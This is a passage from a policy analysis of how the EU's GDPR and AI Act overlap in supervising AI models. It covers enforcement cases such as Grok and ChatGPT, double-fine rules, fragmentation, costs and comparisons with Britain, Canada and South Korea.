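The Commission is still writing procedural rules for cases about AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. Under the draft, companies could see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers.

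As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a model provider, ordered changes to a model or made any commitments binding. Four months is too short to conclude much from this, since the Irish authority's inquiry into Google's model training has lasted more than two years.

### Different choices in Italy, Ireland and Germany

Each member state chooses its own market surveillance authorities. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked for the role in 2024, arguing that it had the necessary independence and experience. In Law 132 of 2025, Parliament instead gave market surveillance to the National Cybersecurity Agency and made the Agency for Digital Italy responsible for the bodies that certify AI systems. Financial supervisors supervise their own sector, and the Garante keeps its powers under the GDPR.

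Italy had reasons to choose a cybersecurity agency, since the AI Act is mostly product safety law and such an agency has engineers who can test software. But the agency answers to the prime minister, which makes it an awkward supervisor for AI used by the police or the courts, where the AI Act requires supervisors to be as independent as a data protection authority. Italy also passed over its own data protection authority, which has more experience of acting against chatbots than any other European regulator.

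In September 2025 Ireland named 15 existing regulators to share the work, including the Data Protection Commission, and planned a new national office to coordinate them. The German government's bill gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. Germany's data protection authorities had argued in 2024 that they should have that role.

These choices have little effect on the supervision of ChatGPT or Gemini, which Article 75 assigns to the AI Office in every country. They matter more for products that smaller firms build on someone else's model. If an Italian employer's recruitment tool automatically rejected Anna, the Garante would check whether the employer was allowed to automate the decision. The cybersecurity agency would check whether the tool allowed proper human oversight, once that duty applies in December 2027. In Ireland, the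 data protection authority would have a formal role under both laws.

### When one authority has to apply another's law

The Court of Justice's main ruling on overlapping supervision, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), arose from a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority. The authority had prohibited Facebook from combining users' data with data from other websites and apps without the users' consent. It based its finding that Facebook had abused its market power partly on a breach of the GDPR. Meta objected that only a data protection authority could establish such a breach.

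The Court allowed the competition authority to examine the GDPR where its own case required it. But it derived a procedure from the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union:

1. The competition authority must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already decided about the same or similar conduct. It may not depart from that decision, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
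2. If it is unsure what the decision covers, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority. It must also do so if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach.
3. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time, and can say that it intends to decide the matter first.
4. If it does not object or does not reply in time, the competition authority can continue on its own.

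Italian courts extended this to consumer law in a dispute over Telepass, the motorway toll company. According to *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (Sarzana, 2026), the Italian competition and consumer authority fined Telepass €2 million for not telling app users that it shared their data with insurers when they asked for a car insurance quote. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled the fine because the authority had never consulted the Garante.

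The consumer authority appealed to the Court of Cassation, arguing that Italian law required it to consult only sector regulators, such as those for energy and insurance, and that the Council of State had invented a new rule. In late June 2026, the Court of Cassation's joint chambers rejected the appeal. They held that the principle of sincere cooperation requires the authority to consult the Garante, even if no Italian statute mentions such a duty.

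The ruling is slightly narrower than Sarzana's summary suggests. The Court of Cassation can review the Council of State's judgments only on questions of jurisdiction, and it decided that the Council of State had not exceeded its powers. Even so, an Italian authority that ignores the Garante in a case about personal data now risks having its fine overturned.

### Does the duty bind the AI Office?

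*Meta Platforms* and the Telepass case both concerned national authorities, but Article 4(3) of the Treaty requires the Union and the member states to assist each other, and the Court of Justice has long held that this duty also applies to EU institutions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it must cooperate with data protection authorities.

It is less certain that the AI Office must follow the four steps. The Court designed them for an authority that interprets the GDPR in order to reach its own decision. The AI Office will seldom need to do that, because a provider's duties under Articles 53 and 55 do not depend on whether it had a legal basis for training. Three situations could still force it to take a position on data protection law:

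- A provider reports a serious incident, and the office has to decide whether an infringement of fundamental rights law, such as the GDPR, occurred.
- The office examines whether a model poses a systemic risk to privacy.
- The office applies the new ban on sexual images, which depends on whether the person shown gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Those words come almost entirely from the GDPR.

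In these cases, the reasons for requiring a competition authority to consult the data protection authority apply just as strongly to the AI Office. If the Irish data protection authority had ruled a company's consent form invalid and the AI Office accepted it, the company would not know which decision to follow. A court would probably require the AI Office to consult the data protection authority first.

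The AI Act offers weaker support for cooperation between the AI Office and data protection authorities. Article 77 obliges market surveillance authorities and rights bodies to cooperate closely, but it leaves the AI Office's role as supervisor of models unclear. A recital applies the principle of sincere cooperation to the AI Office's dealings with the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), but does not mention data protection authorities there. No article sets a deadline for the AI Office and data protection authorities to reply to each other or provides for disagreements between them. The Commission and the EDPB could close this gap in their joint guidelines.

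A data protection authority would likewise have to find out what the AI Office thought of a provider's safeguards before relying on that provider's failure to meet Article 55.

### Two fines for the same conduct

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). This covers administrative fines if they are severe enough to count as punishment, as the largest fines under the GDPR and the AI Act probably are. The rule applies once the first decision is final, normally when no appeal is left.

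The Court of Justice held in *bpost* (2022) that two cases concern "the same offence" if the facts are identical, even if two laws describe them differently. Two Belgian regulators had pursued the postal company bpost over its discounts. A second case is still possible if the laws pursue different, complementary aims, clear rules let the company foresee both cases, and the authorities coordinate and act close together in time. The combined penalty must also match the seriousness of the conduct.

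Most overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act would not meet the test of identical facts. Scraping personal data without a legal basis and failing to publish a training summary are separate acts, even if they concern the same dataset. A leak of users' conversations is a closer case, because one weakness in a model's defences could breach both the GDPR's security rules and Article 55 of the AI Act. If one authority had already fined the provider, the second would have to justify another fine.

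The AI Omnibus did not change Article 101 of the AI Act, which contains no instruction for the Commission to consider a model provider's earlier fines under other laws. For the systems that the AI Office now supervises, under a recital, authorities should consider any final fine imposed on the same provider for the same conduct under EU or national rules. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to fines concerning both models and systems, so the difference affects how clear the rules are more than what the Commission may do.

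The protection against being punished twice for the same conduct often comes late, because large companies appeal for years. Two authorities could both impose fines while neither decision is final, and only the second decision to become final would raise the question of double punishment. The company would then have to ask a court to annul that decision or reduce the fine.

### Grok's sexualised images

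In late 2025 and early 2026, X users posted photographs of real people and told Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of such images showing children at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In mid-January 2026, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Several authorities acted:

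| Authority | Law | Step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | GDPR | Public warning, 8 January | No ban or fine found |
| European Commission | DSA | Formal investigation, 26 January | No decision |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Formal inquiry, 17 February | No decision found |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Extended an existing investigation into X in January | No outcome found |
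| AI Office | AI Act | None known | None |

Britain's online safety and data protection regulators opened their own investigations under British law.

The authorities are investigating different issues raised by the same images. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's functions to the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). The basis for its investigation is Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Irish inquiry concerns the use of people's photographs, which are personal data, and covers the legal basis, data protection by design and the impact assessment. The prosecutors are investigating possible crimes. In March, according to *Le Monde*, they suspected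 that Elon Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value.

These differences would help the authorities justify several penalties. But the Commission and the Irish authority are both likely to examine what safeguards X had when it released the feature. If both fined X for inadequate safeguards, X could argue that it was being punished twice for the same conduct.

The AI Office had no rule to enforce when the Grok scandal began, because none of the AI Act's eight prohibitions covered sexual images and the Commission could not yet fine model providers. While the DSA case was under way, Parliament and the Council added a ban on systems that generate such images to the AI Omnibus, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. If Grok produced such images again, only the AI Office would enforce the AI Act against the company, while the Commission's DSA team and the data protection authorities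 would enforce the DSA and the GDPR. A person who made an image for private reasons would not be a "deployer" under the AI Act and would normally answer only to a criminal court.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of its existing rules. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) assessed Grok, although it was part of X or a closely related system. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She thinks the Commission's handling of such a clear case will show whether the DSA can deal with more disputed risks.

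She is right that X already had a duty to prevent this. But the DSA's risk assessments apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they don't cover a small app made to undress people in photographs. The new ban covers that app, and it doesn't require a regulator to prove that a company misjudged a risk to society as a whole.

X also faces other cases, which don't involve these images and fall under different laws. Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) announced an investigation into X's age checks under Irish media law. In November, the Irish data protection authority asked X to stop training AI on information gathered by its agent, Grok Bot, and EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports that X suspended this training. The request changed X's conduct faster than any of the formal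 cases about the images have.

The Commission may find it hard to combine its powers over Grok under the DSA and the AI Act. Under a recital of the AI Omnibus, it can use evidence collected under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. An AI Act investigation would also normally start from X's DSA risk assessments, which left Grok out.

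## Do two regimes improve oversight or fragment it?

The GDPR and the AI Act together cover more of the harm that general-purpose models can do than either law covers alone. Their overlap adds paperwork, but there is little evidence so far that it has delayed a model or led to contradictory decisions. Most of the documented fragmentation is within the GDPR, because national authorities interpret the same rules differently and disagree about who may decide a case. Evidence on the AI Act is still limited because the AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on models until August 2026.

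Five tests help to compare two regimes with one:

- Harms covered: does some authority have the power to act against each way a model can hurt people?
- Speed: how soon do authorities step in, and how soon do they finish a case?
- Consistency: do different authorities give a company the same answer?
- Decisions that stand: do rulings survive in court?
- Cost: what do companies pay, and what do users lose if products arrive late?

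### The case for two regimes

In July 2024, the EDPB described the GDPR and the AI Act as complementary laws that reinforce each other. Both the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) see the AI Act as making a company test and document its product, and the GDPR as limiting what the company may do with people's data to build and run it. In 2021 the two bodies had asked for a closer link between the laws. They wanted high-risk AI systems to comply with data protection law before they could carry the CE mark, which many products need for sale in the EU. Legislators instead required only that the provider declare compliance.

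The campaign groups noyb and EDRi defend the GDPR partly because they think the AI Act gives individuals too little. EDRi and its allies concluded in April 2024 that the AI Act had failed to set a gold standard for human rights. noyb works mainly through GDPR complaints, such as the one about ChatGPT falsely describing Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer. He could not have complained to the AI Office about this, because the AI Act's rules on models do not require models to be accurate about people.

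The events of 2023 support the view that two regimes improve oversight. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was able to block ChatGPT four months after its launch because the GDPR applies to personal data whatever the technology. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and the ones legislators added took effect only in August 2025, almost three years after the launch.

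However, the ban shows the value of the GDPR more than the value of having both laws. The case for adding the AI Act depends on harms that involve little or no personal data, such as help with building a weapon.

### The case that they fragment

Industry groups say that companies cannot tell what the law requires. In September 2024, Meta, Spotify, SAP and other companies complained in an open letter that regulation had become fragmented and unpredictable, and that data protection authorities had created uncertainty about which data companies could use to train AI models. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years, citing unclear and overlapping rules.

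Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the complaint about fragmentation more weight in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, which counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. These figures cover telecoms, cybersecurity and much else, so they don't measure how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

The most detailed legal analysis is *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study by Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) for the European Parliament's industry committee. They found that many duties are justified individually but become repetitive, inconsistent or unclear when they all apply to the same company. They expect small firms to suffer more than multinationals, which can better absorb the costs.

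The two laws use the term "high risk" differently. Under the GDPR, a company judges how likely and severe the harm would be in its particular case, while under the AI Act, a system is normally high-risk if its use is on a list. The same tool can therefore be high-risk under one law and not the other.

Their most practical example is a software update. Suppose a town council has assessed a recruitment tool under both laws, and the supplier then changes how the tool ranks applicants. If the change is substantial, the supplier must recheck its own compliance with the AI Act. It is less clear when the council, which did not choose the update and may not understand it, must revise its two assessments.

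Graux and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the "cumulative weight and misalignment" of the rules. They also warn that harmonising the two laws could weaken the separate protection each provides, and that the AI Act is too new for definitive evidence of its effects.

The study is less relevant to model developers than to organisations that use AI. Its examples mostly concern high-risk systems, for which the main duties do not start until December 2027, and developers of general-purpose models do not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Omnibus has fixed some of the problems, for example by letting a council reuse parts of its data protection assessment and by widening the exception for bias testing.

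### Which harms would go uncovered under one law?

| Harm | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on Anna's forum post about her surgery | Yes | No |
| A chatbot invents a crime about a real person | Yes | No |
| A chatbot leaks users' conversations | Yes | If it is a serious incident |
| A model helps someone attack a computer network | Rarely | Yes, if the model has systemic risk |
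| Software rejects a job applicant | If no person is really involved | From December 2027, even if a person is involved |
| A company's image generator undresses a real person | Yes | Since 2 December 2026 |
| A developer ignores a copyright opt-out | No | Yes |

Authorities need the GDPR to act for Anna or Holmen, and EU authorities need the AI Act to require a developer to test whether its model helps hackers. The two laws overlap most on leaks and sexual images, where one event can violate both.

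Some harms can escape both laws, for example when a landlord ranks tenants with a chatbot or someone privately misuses a downloaded copy of an open model.

The two laws can also strengthen each other. Graux and colleagues cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who argues that the AI Act changes the balancing test for legitimate interest. A company can hardly claim that its interests outweigh people's rights if its AI system is illegal under EU law. For example, the new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images should make it easier for a data protection authority to reject this claim from companies that provide such systems.

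The table overstates the value of rights that people cannot use. Graux and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to carry out requests for access, correction and erasure once a model has been trained on the data. This is true of the model's parameters, but not of stored datasets or a chatbot's answers. The AI Act does not make erasure easier, so it gives people no extra protection here.

### Have two laws made regulators slower?

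Data protection authorities have acted quickly in emergencies but slowly otherwise. The Garante banned ChatGPT ten days after the data breach of March 2023, but took another 19 months to issue a fine. X suspended its training on European posts within days of the Irish authority's court application, while the authority's inquiry into Google's training has lasted 27 months without a known decision.

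The AI Act did not cause these delays, because its duties for models did not yet apply when most of the cases began. A bigger cause is the time national authorities need to agree. PPC Land (2026) reports that Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's training on public posts on 2 July 2024 and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta had reduced the steps needed to object from eight clicks to three and promised to leave out minors' data. In the EU, Meta paused its plan to train on public posts for almost a year, partly because the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position.

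The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because Brazil only had to reach its own view. The EU's slower process also produced the opinion on AI models that authorities across Europe now use. But the comparison still shows that applying the GDPR consistently takes time, even with only one law involved.

A second law could still slow oversight. Companies may have to answer parallel requests from the AI Office and a data protection authority, and the Irish authority will have to divide its staff between the GDPR and its new tasks under the AI Act. But a specific law can settle questions that would otherwise take years to decide. Legislators banned AI systems for non-consensual sexual images within a year of the Grok scandal, and the ban was in force before the Irish authority's inquiry into those images ended.

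### Do authorities contradict each other?

There is no public case yet of the AI Office and a data protection authority reaching opposite conclusions about a model. They will rarely have to answer the same question.

Disagreements within data protection law are much better documented. Wenlong Li, Yueming Zhang, Qingqing Zheng and Aolan Li compared 19 guidelines that authorities around the world issued between 2020 and 2024. Their article appeared in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* in March 2026. According to PPC Land, they found broad agreement on principles and much less on what companies must do:

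| Question | Level of agreement |
|---|---|
| Can legitimate interest be relevant to AI training? | All 19 guidelines accept this |
| Should people be able to opt out? | High, though the EDPB implies that an opt-out is essential and Spain's authority calls it best practice |
| Do people reasonably expect the training? | Partial; regulators increasingly separate a company's own users from people whose data it got elsewhere |
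| Is large-scale web scraping necessary? | Low |

Only the French authority and that of the German state of Baden-Württemberg listed specific purposes they would accept as legitimate interests, such as detecting fraud. Other authorities used broad descriptions such as improving a product. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) first accepted that developers had no practical alternative to their methods, then required them to justify those methods, especially web scraping.

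The four researchers warn that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality", because authorities often accept minimal safeguards and rarely punish companies for collecting too much data. The problem is weak enforcement as well as inconsistency. Consistent decisions would still protect nobody if every authority accepted a vague description of a company's interest.

The comparison is limited as evidence about the EU in two ways. It includes countries that apply different laws, so Australia's demand for explicit consent before companies use sensitive photographs doesn't show that the GDPR is fragmented. It also stops at the end of 2024, and the EDPB's later draft guidelines on web scraping answer some of the questions on which national authorities differed.

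Authorities that apply the same GDPR have treated the same product differently. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner declared the service unlawful and asked Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores. Most other EU authorities did neither, so Europeans' access to the app depended on where they lived.

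Berlin's request also shows how a second law can help. The commissioner had no direct power over a company in China that ignored her, so she reported the app to the two stores as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The stores then had to review the report.

Under the GDPR, the EDPB settles disagreements between data protection authorities about cross-border cases. When other authorities objected to the fine that the Irish authority proposed for WhatsApp, the EDPB required a substantially higher one. The AI Act needs no such procedure for models, because the AI Office supervises all of them. But only the Court of Justice can settle a dispute between the AI Office and a data protection authority.

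### Which decisions have survived in court?

GDPR fines against large technology companies have a poor record in court. Authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, according to figures from the consultancy Alliance Risk cited by PPC Land. Courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, about €2.8 billion of this.

That figure makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because fines under appeal have not been overturned. The two large annulments of March 2026, for Amazon and OpenAI, total €761 million, and much of the remainder could still be upheld. Meta, for example, is still fighting a €1.2 billion fine in the Irish courts.

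The AI Act played no part in either annulment. The Luxembourg court found that the authority had not properly examined whether Amazon was at fault, and the Rome court held that jurisdiction over the OpenAI case had passed from the Garante to Ireland's authority. The Rome case could have ended the same way under a single AI and data protection law with the same one-stop-shop.

The Rome judgment may also have left nobody able to punish OpenAI's early conduct. According to PPC Land's summary of their analysis, the lawyers Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court did not say that Ireland's authority had gained power over conduct that ended before February 2024. The EDPB's Opinion 8/2019 suggests that the Irish authority can take over such a case, but Christakis and Monga think the question is unsettled and the Court of Justice should answer it. The uncertainty matters most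 for the unreported data breach of March 2023, because OpenAI missed the reporting deadline when it had no establishment in the EU.

They also warn that other companies could do what OpenAI did: launch without an EU office, then open one in a country of their choice before another country's authority finishes its case. Most large AI companies already have a European headquarters, so the risk mainly concerns newcomers.

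Companies cannot escape enforcement of the AI Act's rules on models this way, because the Commission remains responsible wherever a company has its office. Courts may still overturn its decisions for other reasons. The AI Office does not appear to have fined a model provider yet, so there is no record of fines to compare with the GDPR's.

### What do the rules cost?

The best-known figure for the GDPR's cost comes from Draghi. In September 2025, he said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. The figure matches a 2024 working paper by the economists Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng. They did not add up the bills for lawyers, software and staff. They worked the cost out from firms' behaviour:

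1. They took seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider and compared its EU customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR began to apply.
2. They found that EU firms had reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to the American firms.
3. They built an economic model in which firms combine stored data and computing power to produce information.
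4. They calculated how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to change their use of storage and computing this much. The answer was 20% on average.

The method is reasonable, but the result does not show what AI developers pay. The study covers ordinary businesses' use of cloud services in the GDPR's early years, before the AI Act existed. It also counts any reduction in stored data as a response to higher cost. Some firms probably deleted data they had never needed, which is what the GDPR is meant to make them do. Since the study does not put a value on privacy, it cannot show whether the GDPR costs more than it is worth.

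There seems to be no comparable estimate for the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission expected its November 2025 simplification package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers several digital laws and all kinds of companies.

For the largest developers, repeating some documentation probably costs little compared with training a model above the systemic risk threshold, which costs tens of millions of euros or more. They can also take many of the facts for their GDPR assessments from their AI Act files. For smaller firms, the GDPR is usually the heavier burden. A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model does not become a provider under the AI Act, but it still needs a legal basis for any personal data it uses.

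Late launches are easier to document than compliance costs:

| Product | First release | EU release | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish authority wanted more information on data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | The dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |
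| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

All four products reached the EU before August 2025, when the AI Act's first duties for models began. Companies may have been preparing for those duties, but the GDPR better explains the delays of Bard and Meta AI. In Apple's case, the disagreement was about competition law. Sora launched in Britain and the EU at the same time, although Britain has no AI Act.

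These examples support the claim that European rules delay products, but not the claim that the combination of the GDPR and the AI Act does so. Regulation may also have less effect than they suggest, since companies often release products in stages for other reasons, such as language and limited computing capacity.

EU users got each product some months late, or a year and a half late for Meta AI, but Google gave people clearer information and more control over their data before it launched Bard in the EU, and Meta improved its objection form. Whether the wait was worth it depends on whether a person values a new chatbot more than control over old posts. People who appear in the training data but don't use the chatbot lose almost nothing from a delay.

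### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Other countries combine these kinds of law differently:

| Country | AI statute covering models | Data protection case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | Review of 11 developers, from 2025 | Ten made or promised changes by October 2026 |
| Canada | None | ChatGPT, April 2023 to May 2026 | Regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws |
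| South Korea | Since January 2026 | DeepSeek, February to April 2025 | App returned after changes |

The British result shows that a data protection regulator can influence model developers without an AI statute. The ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of riskier training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to changes. The ICO paused its review of xAI because it had opened a formal investigation into Grok.

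The promises described in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) include clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO is still monitoring whether the companies keep them. It had previously obtained changes from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta (ICO, 2026).

DeepSeek's presence on the list is surprising, because the company told the Garante in January 2025 that EU law did not apply to it. It may have changed its attitude as it grew, or found it easier to talk to a regulator that had not banned it. Either way, its cooperation with the ICO did not depend on whether Britain had a separate AI law.

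Having a single regime has not given British developers legal certainty. Stan reports that the ICO thinks current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government. One difficulty is sensitive data, such as health information that a web crawl picks up by accident. Jameson calls this a known problem without a solution in *Mind the gap*, which compares British and EU expectations. He finds that the two broadly agree, but differ in practical detail, in the documents they require and in how they treat sensitive data.

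Britain's approach also leaves out some harms. The ICO can ask how a company protects personal data in its agents, and has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests. But it cannot require companies to check whether a model helps with weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute studies such dangers, but it depends on companies to cooperate.

Britain has also faced complaints about fragmentation. It has no AI statute and relies on data protection, equality and sector-specific laws, which different regulators enforce. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, discusses a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems with existing protections. It also discusses testing before release, which the EU's AI Act at least requires for the most capable models.

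Canada has gone further than any EU country in judging how a company trained its models. The federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation into ChatGPT on 4 April 2023, five days after Italy's ban, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it. They examined where OpenAI got the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association. In a 128-page report published on 6 May 2026, they concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws in developing and deploying ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026).

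The Canadian investigation was slow, taking more than three years, and OpenAI had replaced both models by the time it finished. It did better on consistency, since four regulators with different laws wrote one report. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* covers the differences between jurisdictions in a separate part. EU authorities could also investigate jointly under Article 62 of the GDPR, but in the ChatGPT cases they shared a taskforce and kept separate case files.

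The findings may last longer than the Garante's fine did, partly because the federal commissioner could not impose a fine under the law he applied. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, he has argued that existing privacy laws apply to AI but that updated ones would help. A bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

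South Korea is the closest match to the EU because it has both an AI law and a data protection law. Its AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and sets extra duties for high-impact uses and for very large models. The science ministry supervises the act, while a separate commission enforces the data protection law.

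The two Korean laws carry very different penalties. The AI Basic Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. The data protection commission can fine companies a share of their turnover, so a large developer has much more reason to worry about the data protection law. In the EU, both laws allow very large fines.

The commission had also dealt with DeepSeek before the AI Basic Act applied. In February 2025, it had the app removed from Korean app stores and asked the company to revise its privacy policy. Koreans could download the app again in late April. In Italy, the Garante's ban was still in force more than a year later. The company's willingness to cooperate probably explains this difference better than the number of laws does.

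South Korea's experience therefore provides little evidence yet on whether two regimes work well together. It could become a useful comparison once the country's science ministry starts issuing fines, because a company that breaks both laws would face a small penalty under one and a large one under the other.

### Would the proposed remedies help?

Joint guidelines are the easiest remedy, since they require no change in the law. The Commission and the EDPB have already drafted joint guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, as LexBlog notes. Their guidelines on the AI Act are late. Graux and colleagues wanted such guidance to include shared templates for impact assessments and to explain what a developer must do when someone asks it to erase or correct data in a language model.

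The topics announced so far for the guidelines do not include erasure requests, a serious omission because developers and regulators still disagree about whether a filter is enough to satisfy them. Guidelines also cannot bind courts or create new powers. They would reduce uncertainty for companies that want to comply, but would not stop a company from choosing a favourable authority.

Mutual recognition of assessments could mean that an assessment under one law counts towards the other, which the AI Omnibus now partly allows. It could also mean that authorities in one country accept an assessment approved by authorities in another. The second kind would help a software firm that sells the same recruitment tool in ten countries more than it would help model developers, who already deal with one AI Office and, if they have an EU headquarters, usually one lead data protection authority.

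In both versions, recognising another assessment would remove protection as well as paperwork if a thorough report on cyberattacks could replace an analysis of people's privacy. An authority should therefore accept the facts from another assessment, such as the description of the system, but still check whether the analysis covers the rights that authority has to protect.

Graux and colleagues would also like the AI Office to consider written agreements with the EDPB and other bodies. The Netherlands and Britain already have forums where their digital regulators coordinate. An agreement between the AI Office and the data protection authorities could set deadlines for replying to each other and rules for sharing files, neither of which the AI Act provides. This is probably the easiest way to prevent conflicts between the two laws, but it would work only if companies could not block the exchange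 by arguing that the AI Office may use its files solely for AI Act purposes.

Graux and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, a single digital regulator in each member state with separate chambers for different fields. Difficult questions would go to EU level, where one opinion would override the national ones. Their ideal system would have no separate AI Act, only common rules for all digital products, though they admit that this is naive in the short or even medium term.

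The AI Office could not take over GDPR enforcement unless legislators first made it independent, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection and the Office is part of the Commission. Having a single regulator in each country would be legally easier, but would not resolve the disagreements between regulators in Rome, Dublin and Berlin.

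Moving the largest GDPR cases to EU level would address those disagreements more directly. In 2022, the EDPS called for a pan-European enforcement model. Moving these cases would give the GDPR something like the AI Act's arrangement for models, with one supervisor whose powers do not depend on where a company is based. But if that supervisor were slow or cautious, no other authority could impose a ban as quickly as the Garante did, unless national authorities kept their emergency powers.

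Legislators have chosen a smaller reform, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which will set deadlines for cross-border GDPR investigations from April 2027. Investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, extendable by up to 12 months in complex cases. Under those limits, the Irish authority's inquiry into Google would already be due to conclude. The regulation targets a delay that people and companies have experienced, but it will not make the EDPB's guidance uniform or prevent long appeals.

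The Data Omnibus would instead reduce friction by changing the duties themselves. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the Parliament's internal market committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) distinguish administrative simplification from more substantive changes to the rules. According to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*, they found that the Commission's proposals tend to weaken data protection and the supervision of AI.

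A single portal for breach reports would save companies time without weakening the rights of the people affected. Narrowing the definition of personal data, which the Council has rejected, would reduce companies' duties, but only by removing some of people's rights.
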